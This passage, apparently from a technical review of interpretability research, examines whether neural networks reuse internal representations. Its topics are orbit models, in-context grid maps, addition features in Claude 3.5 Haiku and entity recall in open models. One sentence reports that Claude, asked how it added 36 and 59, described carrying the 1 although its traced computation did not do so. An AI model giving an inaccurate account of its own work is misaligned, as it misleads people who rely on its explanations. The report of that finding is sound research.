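Vafa and colleagues also report that networks with better probe scores do better on these questions, with correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 in accuracy. They give the size of each correlation but not its sign. Calculating the correlations from their published scores gives the same three sizes, but all three are negative, meaning that networks with higher ratios of R-IB to (1 − D-IB) were less accurate. An untrained network with a D-IB of 0.990, close to random guessing, accounts for much of the effect, but the correlations are also negative among the five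 trained networks alone. These results therefore do not support using the ratio to predict how well a network will handle a new question.

### Why the orbit network failed

A network may fail on a new question because it has no record of the relevant state, because it has one that fine-tuning doesn't use, or because its original task never required the variable. Later work gives some support to each explanation.

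Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the orbit network that Vafa and colleagues had released and blamed the way it receives positions. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random vector, so the network has to learn from data which bins are close together in space. It learned this imperfectly. The best linear map from the learned vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. The network can't compute distances or forces without accurate positions. But these vectors are only the input to its first layer, and its accurate predictions suggest that later layers locate the planets much better.

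Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the shape (about 0.9). The network with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately. This supports the third explanation: a network can predict orbits well by fitting an ellipse, as Kepler did, without calculating a force.

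The evidence that the other network learned Newton's law is weaker. For short time steps Δt,

acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

All the orbits in this experiment had the same central mass, so force was proportional to acceleration. A linear probe could therefore find the force in any activation that held the two input positions and the network's prediction. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, which don't show whether a new computation could use the force.

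Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, changed the training instead. They trained a transformer to predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as its next position. The transformer's forecasts improved, even though it didn't use its angular momentum output to make them. Training one reader thus improved another, as we would expect if both used some of the same internal state, although the extra task may have helped in a more general way. Christou and colleagues also warn that a better estimate of a physical quantity doesn't automatically make long forecasts more reliable.

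Gupta, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers to predict both the state of a Rubik's Cube and the moves that solve it. This made the networks' representation of the state easier to read with probes and to edit. Probe accuracy also strongly predicted how much a network gained from later reinforcement learning, so a better representation of the state can help with further training, at least when the new task involves the same puzzle.

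### Maps that a model learns from its prompt

A language model can also build a representation from its prompt and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and prompted models with a long random walk between neighbouring words. As the walk went on, the models' internal representations of neighbouring words moved closer together and came to reflect the grid.

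The researchers then showed the models up to ten examples of a rule, such as "move two steps down", and asked them to apply it to a new word. Four open models, from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families, got only about 40% right on a four-by-four grid and did worse in most other settings. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some scored above 75%, so the rule wasn't their main difficulty. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, both since superseded, did better when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

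Lepori and colleagues call such representations *inert*. The grid was clearest in the representations of words in the walk, and less clear when the same words appeared in the examples of the rule. This may be another case of the problem that Mozer and colleagues described, in which early layers at later positions can't read a result that the model computed in deeper layers. Lepori and colleagues suggest that making the map available to earlier layers might help.

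Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found a simpler one. They put complete worked examples before the question, each with its own walk and a different arrangement of words. This improved accuracy in nine models from seven families. Probes recovered the grid equally well with and without the examples, but with the examples, removing the directions that carried the grid did more damage relative to removing random directions.

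The same information can therefore affect a new answer under one prompt but have little effect under another. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that the models also learn shortcuts, such as ruling out some candidate answers, so the map accounts for only part of the improvement. The map's directions changed so much that probes trained on prompts with worked examples failed on prompts without them. The examples may therefore have given an existing representation a new reader, or led the model to store the map in directions that existing readers could use.

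### Training for a compact state

Teoh and colleagues' next-latent prediction, mentioned earlier with the taxi data, is meant to produce a usable state during the original training. The small network that predicts the transformer's next activation can't look back at earlier tokens, so the transformer's current activation has to contain whatever information the prediction requires. Ideally, the result is a *belief state*, a complete summary of whatever matters for predicting later tokens.

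On the taxi data, this raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71. When random detours replaced 75% of the turns, the share of valid routes rose from 85% to 95%, though training to predict several tokens ahead did equally well on detours. The activations' effective rank, which measures roughly how many dimensions they occupy, fell from 160 to 53. But a low rank doesn't rule out copies. In the two-copy toy model, the activations lie along a single line because the copies always agree.

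An experiment by Teoh and colleagues on children's stories came closer to testing new readers of a network's representation. They froze several trained networks and fitted new linear probes to predict words up to 20 tokens ahead. The probes on the network with next-latent prediction did best at long range. Although these probes were new readers, they still predicted only upcoming text.

A belief state needs to contain only what affects future tokens. Positions 2 and 3 on the five-position line allow the same next steps, but a belief state must distinguish them because only position 3 allows two steps left in a row. On the strip of Othello squares, black's only move turns every disc black on both boards, so the owner of C doesn't affect any later move. A perfect belief state could leave it out, and a new reader could then only guess who was ahead. On a full board, the disc on C would usually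 affect later moves through its column or diagonals. A planet's mass, by contrast, has almost no effect on the positions that the orbit network predicts, so even ideal training of this kind would do little to make the network record it.

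## Addition features reused across texts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The orbit network needed extra training before it could give any answer to a question about force. A language model must often apply something it already does elsewhere, such as adding two numbers, to a new text without further training. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds in an arithmetic exercise and in texts with no plus sign.

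### How the model adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how the model completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. To find out what each feature does, they recorded its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The model uses two main pathways in parallel, along with a third whose precision is between theirs.

One pathway estimates the size of the sum. Features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates one for "the sum is near 92". The other determines the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 plus 9" feature, which activates one for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

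Nothing in this graph corresponds to carrying a 1 from the ones column to the tens, the method children learn at school. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1, although the graph for its answer contained the same features as before.

The "6 plus 9" feature acts as one entry in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why a network might need such entries. Suppose a feature adds a contribution p from the first number's last digit to a contribution q from the second's, and activates if the total is positive. Then

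[p(6) + q(9)] + [p(7) + q(8)] = [p(6) + q(8)] + [p(7) + q(9)]

If both totals on the left are positive, at least one total on the right must be positive too. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" that activates for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 would therefore also activate for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, whose sums end in 4 and 6. The network can avoid this with an intermediate step that has separate features for different pairs of digits.

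Edits to the model mostly confirmed the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, the last-digit pathway weakened, the size pathway stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Reversing the features for the final 9 instead gave 91. The tens digit stayed the same in both edits, which suggests that the two pathways are separable. Doubling the remaining last digit would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but the second edit would then have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

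### The same feature in tables and citations

Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 plus 9" feature active in a wide range of ordinary text:

| Text | What the model has to add | Number in the text | Edit to the feature reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| "calc: 36+59=" | 36 + 59 | 95 | yes |
| Astronomical table | minute 6 + about 39 minutes | minute 45 | no |
| Column of costs | $26,880 + $8,970 | $35,820 | no |
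| Journal citation | 1959 + 36 | 1995 | yes |

In the astronomical table, earlier observations lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so it should end around minute 45. The cost column has a small error, since the exact sum is $35,850, but the relevant digits are probably the thousands, where 26 plus about 9 gives 35.

The model has to predict the publication year of an article cited from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number. The attribution graph contains features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. These combine with five features, including "6 plus 9", that also appear in the graphs for plain arithmetic.

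When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "6 plus 9" feature, the direct effect on the answer was weak, but the indirect effect, through later features for the sum and the output, was strong enough to change the prediction. Measuring only the direct effect would have badly underestimated the feature's influence. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, exactly as the new feature requires and as in the swap of Texas for California.

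For the two tables, the evidence is only that the feature is active. A stronger test would make the same replacement in all four texts and check each answer.

### Many inputs and many uses

The tables and the citation are examples of *fan-in*, where many different inputs lead to one feature. Fan-in saves the model a lot of learning. A complete table for adding two last digits has 100 entries, so separate tables for twenty kinds of text would need 2,000. With one shared table, the model only has to learn to work out the two numbers for each kind of text.

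But fan-in doesn't show that a result has several uses. In all four texts, the "6 plus 9" feature helps the model write a number with a 5 in the right place, and the features that read it may be much the same each time. The texts also share only a procedure, which the model stores in its weights and runs afresh for each text, whereas the taxi's behaviours might share a record of a particular fact, the taxi's location.

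Lindsey and colleagues give an example of fan-out with the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which the model completes with 27. In the attribution graph, the "4 plus 5" features promote the answer "9", which would be right for a simple sum but is wrong here. They also feed features that use 9 as an intermediate step in the multiplication, which favours the correct answer. Features that respond to the type of expression help this second effect outweigh the first.

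The result of 4 + 5 therefore has two functionally different uses on a single prompt, which none of the citation or table examples shows. Lindsey and colleagues call the graph suggestive but report no edit to test it. A researcher could replace "4 plus 5" with "4 plus 4" and check whether the answer becomes 24 and the competing push towards "9" becomes a push towards "8". If only one changed, the two uses would probably rely on different copies of the sum.

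### Table entries or rotations

Claude's addition features closely resemble the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in four open models. Their *indirect* heuristics respond to one of the two numbers and supply information to later neurons, while *direct* heuristics respond to a pattern in both numbers and promote matching answers. Ameisen and colleagues found both kinds in Claude, and almost no feature represented the complete answer before the last layers.

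Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something that sounds much more systematic. They found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as a generalised helix, which combines a number's size with its position on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × n/T. The models add two numbers with what Kantamneni and Tegmark call the Clock algorithm, which amounts to adding their angles:

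| Circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The larger circle would be enough if the angles were exact, but an error of 10° shifts its result by nearly 3. The same error on the smaller circle shifts the last digit by less than a third of a unit. Using both circles gives a rough size and an exact last digit, as Claude's two pathways do. Ameisen and colleagues describe the features they found as essentially high- and low-precision versions of this method.

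A single neuron can fit both accounts. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that activates when an even and an odd number are added, and another that activates when two even numbers are added. Each looks like a simple heuristic, and together they compute the sum's position on a "circle" with period 2, meaning whether it is odd or even. When the researchers removed both neurons, the model shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

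Researchers disagree about how organised these neurons are. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that an unordered combination of heuristics explains most of the models' accuracy, and that the models use no robust algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark report "striking evidence" that models trained on general text learn complex mathematical algorithms. Both teams studied GPT-J, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement.

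Later evidence suggests that addition is more organised than the word "bag" implies. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama that form separate groups with periods from 2 to 100. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points to the right position on the circle for that period. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) also reports separate groups of neurons for different digit positions across a wide range of models. These findings weaken Freeborn's contrast between the rotations in a small network trained on modular addition and the patchwork in language models.

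The periodic account is incomplete too. Ameisen and colleagues found important features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which can't be described as circles. Feucht and colleagues think they probably missed neurons with longer periods, because keeping only the 28 neurons they found in that layer caused errors mainly when both numbers were large. In Nikankin and colleagues' study, about 45% of the neurons that matter for each operator matter only for that operator, so a method for addition can't explain all of a model's arithmetic.

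"6 plus 9" may also not be a natural unit of Claude's computation. According to the review of circuit tracing, transcoders can break a geometric structure into separate lookup rules. The argument for table entries also assumes that a neuron only adds its inputs. Llama's neurons multiply two such sums, so the same restriction doesn't apply to them. When the question is about months, weekdays or hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take a different number through each factor. The replacement that produced 1998 doesn't settle the matter, because it would change the last digit from 5 to 8 under either account.

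### One sum, four kinds of answer

Months and weekdays offer a better test of fan-out, because a model can convert the same sum into different kinds of answer. Feucht and colleagues show that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 (for August) to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It doesn't move halfway around a circle of twelve, as one might guess from Engels and colleagues' earlier finding that language models represent weekdays and months in circles.

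They found that weekdays and months form circles at the tokens that name them. At the final token, where the model combines the month with the number to add, a circle for the answer appeared reliably only from layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18. So the circle accurately represents the calendar, but the addition doesn't seem to rely on it.

To test whether months and ordinary sums share a representation, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find directions for the result of each task. They then exchanged activations between the tasks in both directions:

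- They put the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, which should produce February. At layer 18, the model gave the predicted answer about as often as it normally gets such questions right. The success rate was at least 40% for months, weekdays and hours.
- They put the activation from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, which should produce 14. The expected sum came out in over 60% of cases, counting some where the model added an extra hundred and answered 114.

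The sums 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but in the second exchange the model gave a different number for each. The representation at layer 18 must therefore contain the sum. The exchange also recovered the correct sum in 63% of the cases where Llama gave the wrong month, as with "twenty months after October". When it did, the model had the right sum but apparently failed to turn it into a month.

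This is the best evidence here for one representation with several uses, because the same sum can become a number, a month, a weekday or an hour. The shared neurons support this, since all but one of those that passed the researchers' threshold for months, weekdays or hours are also among the 28 for ordinary addition. Removing those 28 cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

However, the exchanges used directions learned from both tasks, which is a less strict test than learning directions from one task and applying them to another. Feucht and colleagues came closer to the stricter test. They trained probes only on ordinary addition and used them to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. But they had to amplify the signal tenfold, which suggests that these directions carry only part of what the later layers use.

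### How much addition problems have in common

Selected examples can't show how common reuse is. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) measured reuse across problems written in symbols, Python code and words. In three Llama models, they ranked neurons by their effect on the answer in each format and selected those that ranked highly in all three formats. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer.

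They then found problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another. For Llama-3-8B, they copied the shared neurons' activity from a successful run into a failed run where the problem was written in symbols. This corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction failures and 80 to 85% of multiplication failures. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from how strongly the shared neurons activate, and that the formats don't use separate circuits. That seems right for the last stage of the computation. But they copied activity at the final token from layer 16 onwards, including the activity of the neurons that write the answer. The copied activity may just supply the right answer to a run that went wrong much earlier, for example because the model misread the problem. So the experiment doesn't show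 that the formats share the earlier steps that select and move the numbers.

The shared neurons also behave somewhat differently in each format. Only 53.9% of the shared addition neurons received exactly the same heuristic labels in all three formats, although most of the others kept some of their labels. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses such overlap to predict whether a model can solve individual problems in another format.

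Estimates of reuse also depend heavily on what researchers count. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) scores how consistently the same parts recur in circuits for different prompts of one task. For addition in Gemma-2-2B, the score was 4% for neurons and 41% for dictionary features. For whole components, it was at least 91% on every task. An addition table should produce a low score for neurons because 36 + 59 and 22 + 13 require different entries, so the low score doesn't mean that each problem has its own method. A high score for whole components is weak evidence of sharing, since one MLP contains thousands of neurons that may do unrelated things.

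Reuse also has limits outside arithmetic. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found largely separate circuits for language and arithmetic in five models. Even circuits for parsing sentences transferred poorly to parsing arithmetic expressions, and vice versa. Claude's addition features may serve many kinds of text, probably because those texts all require addition.

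### Addition and world models

The sum 6 + 9 ends in 5 in every situation, so an entry in an addition table doesn't track the state of anything. In the citation, the latent variable is the year of publication, and the "6 plus 9" feature helps the model write it. The feature also appears in other texts, which shows that the model can apply one procedure to different subjects. This is more general than a separate rule for each journal or each kind of table, but a pocket calculator is just as general without having a model of journals or planets.

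Using heuristics for addition doesn't count against a world model either, since local rules can produce a value that many later computations use. Nobody has tested whether many later computations use the year in the citation. If they do, changing 1995 to 1998 should also change the model's answer to whether the article appeared before 1997, but the experiment measured only the predicted year.

The features for the journal's founding date are a more promising place to look for a world model. The citation doesn't state that date, so the model must supply it from training. Lindsey and colleagues leave open what makes the model add in such a text and how it finds the right numbers. A researcher could change the founding date these features represent from 1960 to 1950, then check whether the predicted year for volume 36 becomes 1985 and whether the model also gives a different age for the journal.

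## One entity and the many relations asked about it

Cities make better test cases than journals, because a language model can answer many questions about each one. For example, we can ask which country Paris is in, which continent it is on and which language people speak there. Researchers call Paris the *subject*, what we ask about it the *relation*, and the answer the *attribute*. All three answers depend on which city the prompt names, so the model could use one representation of Paris for all of them.

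The entity's name is in the prompt, so it isn't a latent variable, but a model has more to infer when the name spans several tokens or has several spellings. The entity's attributes are always latent.

### From the name to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied about 1,200 prompts in each of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. A typical prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple". Their account has three steps:

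1. In the early layers, MLPs add information about the subject to the residual stream at the last token of its name. This is *subject enrichment*.
2. Attention carries the relation ("is owned by") to the final position of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the final position attend to the subject's last token and extract the attribute.

To find the order of the steps, researchers stopped the final position from attending to other positions, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt cut it by 35 to 45% and had the largest effect in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject.

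To see what enrichment adds, they applied the output matrix to the subject's vector and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "NFL", "football" and "retired". In the upper layers, nearly half of the listed tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off GPT-2's early MLPs reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

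When the subject comes before the relation, enrichment can't depend on the question. The model draws on the same activations at Joe Montana's name whether the prompt goes on to ask about his sport or his birthplace.

The extraction step is less uniform. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the right answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer. That share fell to 30.2% when the final position couldn't attend to the subject. In the subject's vector, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among some 50,000 tokens, so the heads do more than copy the top-ranked tokens.

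### One linear map for each relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how complicated the path from subject to attribute is. Let s be the subject's vector at a middle layer, and let F(s) be the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the attribute. They tested whether, for a given relation,

F(s) ≈ W s + b

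with the same W and b for every subject. They estimated both from the model's own slopes instead of training a probe:

W = average of ∂F/∂s over the examples

b = average of F(s) − (∂F/∂s) s over the examples

Here ∂F/∂s is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in the output changes when each number in s changes slightly. If s were a single number, with F(2) = 7 and a slope of 3 at s = 2, W would be 3 and b would be 7 − 3 × 2 = 1. The map would then predict F(4) = 3 × 4 + 1 = 13.

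For each relation, they averaged over eight examples. The estimated slopes were too shallow, so they also multiplied W by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J).

They tested this on 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts. Most were factual, but some concerned common sense (the colour of a banana), language, or biases such as the gender a model assumes for a doctor. On new subjects, the linear map's output matched the model's more than 60% of the time for 48% of the relations. The map did much worse when applied to the subject's original token vector, so it relies on what the early layers add.

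Linear methods did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues suggest there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

They also used the map in reverse, to work out how to change a subject's vector so that the model gives a different attribute o′ in place of o:

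Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice they used an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions of W. The edit can make GPT-J output that Miles Davis played the guitar. For the relations they plotted, it worked about as well as replacing the whole vector with that of a guitarist. But they measured success only on the relation that supplied W, so we can't tell from this result whether GPT-J's answer about Miles Davis's birthplace changed as well.

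Their last experiment shows that the true answer can be recovered from the vector even when the model gives a false one. They repeated in GPT-J's prompt that the capital of England is Oslo, which made it answer "Oslo". The linear map for capitals can still recover "London" from the vector for "England". Across 11,891 prompts with repeated falsehoods like this, the appropriate map ranked the true answer first 54% of the time, compared with only 2% for the model itself.

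### Contributions that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up the Facts* that several components of the open model Pythia-2.8b promote the right answer for different reasons. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", *subject heads* attend to the Colosseum and promote facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". *Relation heads* attend to the word "country" and promote many countries, including Italy and Spain. *Mixed heads* do both, and MLPs also promote answers of the right kind.

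Suppose the subject heads add 3 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". Each group alone raises two answers equally, but together they raise "Italy" by 5, "Rome" by 3 and "Spain" by 2, so "Italy" gets the largest increase.

Subject heads extract much the same facts whatever the prompt asks for. For example, one still promotes "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Heads for different attributes can therefore read the same position on a single prompt. This makes them mechanically distinct readers of that position, though each may read a different direction in the vector.

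Relation heads mostly don't read the subject. Patching the main ones did not reduce performance on average. A component can therefore help produce "Italy" without using any representation of the Colosseum, so counting every component that promotes the right answer would overstate the number of readers. Chughtai and colleagues add that relation heads may depend more on the subject in larger models.

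### An identity or a bundle of answers

These results fit two different arrangements. The vector for Paris may hold an *identity*, a pattern that means only "Paris". Each reader then has its own lookup table, so the country reader turns "Paris" into "France" and the language reader turns it into "French". Alternatively, the vector may hold a *bundle* of answers that the early layers have already looked up, with "France", "Europe" and "French" in separate directions. Each reader then only has to copy the answer it needs.

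Either way, many computations read the same vector at the same position, but only the identity is a single variable with many readers. A bundle holds several variables, much like a list of prepared answers, and each might have only one reader.

Geva and colleagues found signs of both. Enrichment adds words like "NFL" to the subject's vector, which suggests a bundle. Yet for 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, an attention head's weights already linked a token in the subject's name to the answer. In those cases the reader seems to store the fact, as it would if the vector supplied only the subject's identity.

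The linear maps don't settle the question either, because a lookup table can be linear. Suppose the model gives each city its own direction, with Paris at (1, 0, 0), Lyon at (0, 1, 0) and Tokyo at (0, 0, 1). The matrix that maps the first two to France and the third to Japan is a lookup table. Since a linear function has the same slopes everywhere, the method of Hernandez and colleagues would recover the whole table even from examples that left out Lyon.

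Edits give clearer predictions. The table shows what should happen if a researcher edits the vector for Paris with values from Tokyo:

| Edit | Country | Continent | Language | Latitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | France | Europe | French | 49° N |
| Whole vector, under either arrangement | Japan | Asia | Japanese | 36° N |
| Identity | Japan | Asia | Japanese | 36° N |
| Country, if the model stores every answer separately | Japan | Europe | French | 49° N |
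| Country, if the model works out continent and language from it | Japan | Asia | Japanese | 49° N |

Swapping the whole vector is the easiest edit, but it can't distinguish a representation of the city's identity from a bundle of separate facts about the city. Changing only the country can, provided the questions include something that varies within a country, such as latitude. Otherwise, a model that derives the continent and the language from the country would appear to have changed its representation of the city. Those answers would share a representation of France, not of Paris. In the Dallas example, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the state in this way to name the capital. A later section describes a country swap tested with sixteen questions.

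Some evidence suggests that models look up facts stated in the prompt by identity. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a small subspace in which position along one direction appears to correspond to an entity's index in the text, and position along another to a relation's index. The subspace is divided into a grid, with one cell for each pairing of entity and relation, and moving an activation across a cell boundary changes the predicted attribute. The model still has to use these indices to find the attribute.

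### Changing the country and nothing else

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset for making such selective edits. It contains 3,552 cities, each with a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. It also covers 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations, with four or five attributes each.

For every attribute, a method has to find a part of the subject's vector that carries that attribute alone. The researchers exchange this part between two entities and ask about all the attributes. For an edit to the country of Paris, using Tokyo as the source, the scores are

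Cause = share of country questions answered with the new value (Japan)

Iso = share of other questions answered with the old value (Europe, French and so on)

total = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Ordinary distributed alignment search has no reason to protect the other answers, so Huang and colleagues developed a *multi-task* version, which also penalises a subspace when exchanging it changes any other attribute. They applied several methods to Llama2-7B at the last token of each entity's name and reported the best layer for each:

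| Method | Total on new entities | Total on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task search | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An edit that did nothing would total about 50%, because its Cause would be zero and its Iso nearly 100%. The sparse autoencoder's features therefore did slightly worse than no edit, although its dictionary was small by today's standards. Multi-task search did better than no edit, but it should have been able to score much closer to 100% if the model stored the answers cleanly and separately.

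With ordinary search, an edit to a city's continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task search removed most such side effects and could separate language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. Every other supervised method had trouble with the same two pairs.

The link between country and language could arise because the model works out the language from the country. It could also arise because the two rarely vary independently, so training did little to separate them. Neither explanation works well for latitude and longitude, since a city's latitude doesn't determine its longitude. The model may store a location as a whole, or these two questions may be hard to separate because they have the same kind of answer.

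Testing an edit on new entities helps to show whether the model has stored a city's country or only its identity. An edit learned from Paris and Tokyo should move Lyon to Japan if all French cities share a "France" direction. If each city had its own direction, the edit shouldn't be able to do this, because there would be no reason to expect it to involve the directions for Lyon and Osaka.

In Llama2-7B, the answer depended on the layer. The country edits found in the earliest layers failed on new cities. From layer 8 they changed the country fairly reliably, and by layer 16, halfway through the model, the Iso score had risen from 0.5 to 0.8. The most natural reading is that the model starts with something close to an identity for the city and expands it into a partly separated bundle of attributes. Readers in different layers could then be using different representations. But the researchers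 edited only the last token of each name, and an optimised subspace may contain directions that the model doesn't normally use.

### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models released between 2019 and 2023. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which are newer but far smaller than today's leading models. They copied the entity's vector from one layer into all later layers. The earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly was, on average, layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. The claim that early layers do the essential processing of the subject holds in both models.

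There is less support for the idea of a single enriched vector. Hochman and colleagues removed layers from the processing of the entity until they could remove no more, and several were usually still necessary. In over 80% of cases, they found a second set of layers, generally deeper in the model, that could produce the same answer. They don't know whether the model normally uses these alternatives. In Llama, supplying only the finished vector to the later layers failed in 44.5% of cases, so some readers evidently need earlier versions of the vector too.

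These prompts also limit what we can conclude about bundles, because in most of them the relation came before the entity, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The model has already processed the relation when it reaches her name, so it might compute only her mother tongue.

Models also seem to differ in where they store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models, but reports that Qwen-based models rely more on attention.

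The best evidence for an identity nevertheless comes from a Qwen model. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call *entity cells*, single MLP neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one entity, whatever the prompt says about it. For 99% of 200 popular entities in Qwen2.5-7B, the best candidate was in the first six layers.

Reversing and amplifying the activity of the Barack Obama cell reduced a normalised score for recalling facts about him from 1 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The researchers found a similar selective effect for 131 of the 200 entities. They then replaced each name with "X", gave that position an average entity's vector, and switched on the cell for the missing entity. On questions the model could already answer with the name present, a correct answer was among its top five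 predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's cell.

Most alternative spellings of Obama's name activated the same cell, and the researchers saw similar stability for acronyms and for Paris in several languages. The cell is a better candidate for a latent variable because it responds to more than a particular token. A single neuron's output also counts as one representation under the test for directions that always occur together, even if it contains the beginnings of several answers. Later layers could still expand that output into a bundle, as seems to happen in Llama2-7B.

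Yona and colleagues used at most two questions per entity and chose the activation strength separately for each one, which they acknowledge may inflate the results. They found early candidates in six other models, but editing them had weaker and less consistent effects. Entity cells may therefore be common in Qwen2.5-7B but not the usual way language models identify things.

When a name has several tokens, the convention is to read the entity at the last one, as Huang and colleagues and *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) do. But *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a model reproduces the name better from the average of all the tokens' vectors than from the last token's vector alone, so part of the identity may sit at earlier tokens. This could help explain why Hochman and colleagues, who used the last token, could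 recover the full name along only 12.9% of Llama's main computation paths and 9.1% of Qwen's.

### The same edit under two questions

The closest thing to a common edit in these models comes from Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*. They replaced one entity with another in a question and recorded how the activations changed halfway through the model. Then they added that change to the activations for a different question about the original entity, and compared the effect with replacing the name in that question.

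The six models, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, have 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In Qwen and Llama, with plain text prompts, the transferred change reduced the error by 38 to 51% compared with predicting no change. Gemma reached 58 to 69%, but only when the prompt included its usual beginning-of-text marker. In free generation, the best transfers reproduced the model's new answer word for word in only 5 to 23% of cases.

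Even a large effect can be misleading, as an example with two pieces of software shows. Replacing SLIB with JDeveloper should move a question about the developer towards "Oracle Corporation" and a question about the programming language towards "Java". An edit that simply promoted "Oracle Corporation" everywhere would get part of the total change right without supplying a fact that each question could use. Chen and colleagues therefore split the change in two. Let δ₁ be the first question's shift towards Oracle and away from Java, and δ₂ the second question's shift towards Java and away from Oracle. Then

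selective part = (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2

shared part = (δ₁ − δ₂) / 2

If δ₁ = 5 and δ₂ = −1, the answers to both questions have moved towards Oracle, with a shared part of 3 and a selective part of 2. In the smallest models, with plain text prompts, the transfer mainly reproduced the shared part. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it also reduced the error in the selective part by 34 to 36% on new sets of entities. A change recorded for a different pair of entities had almost no effect.

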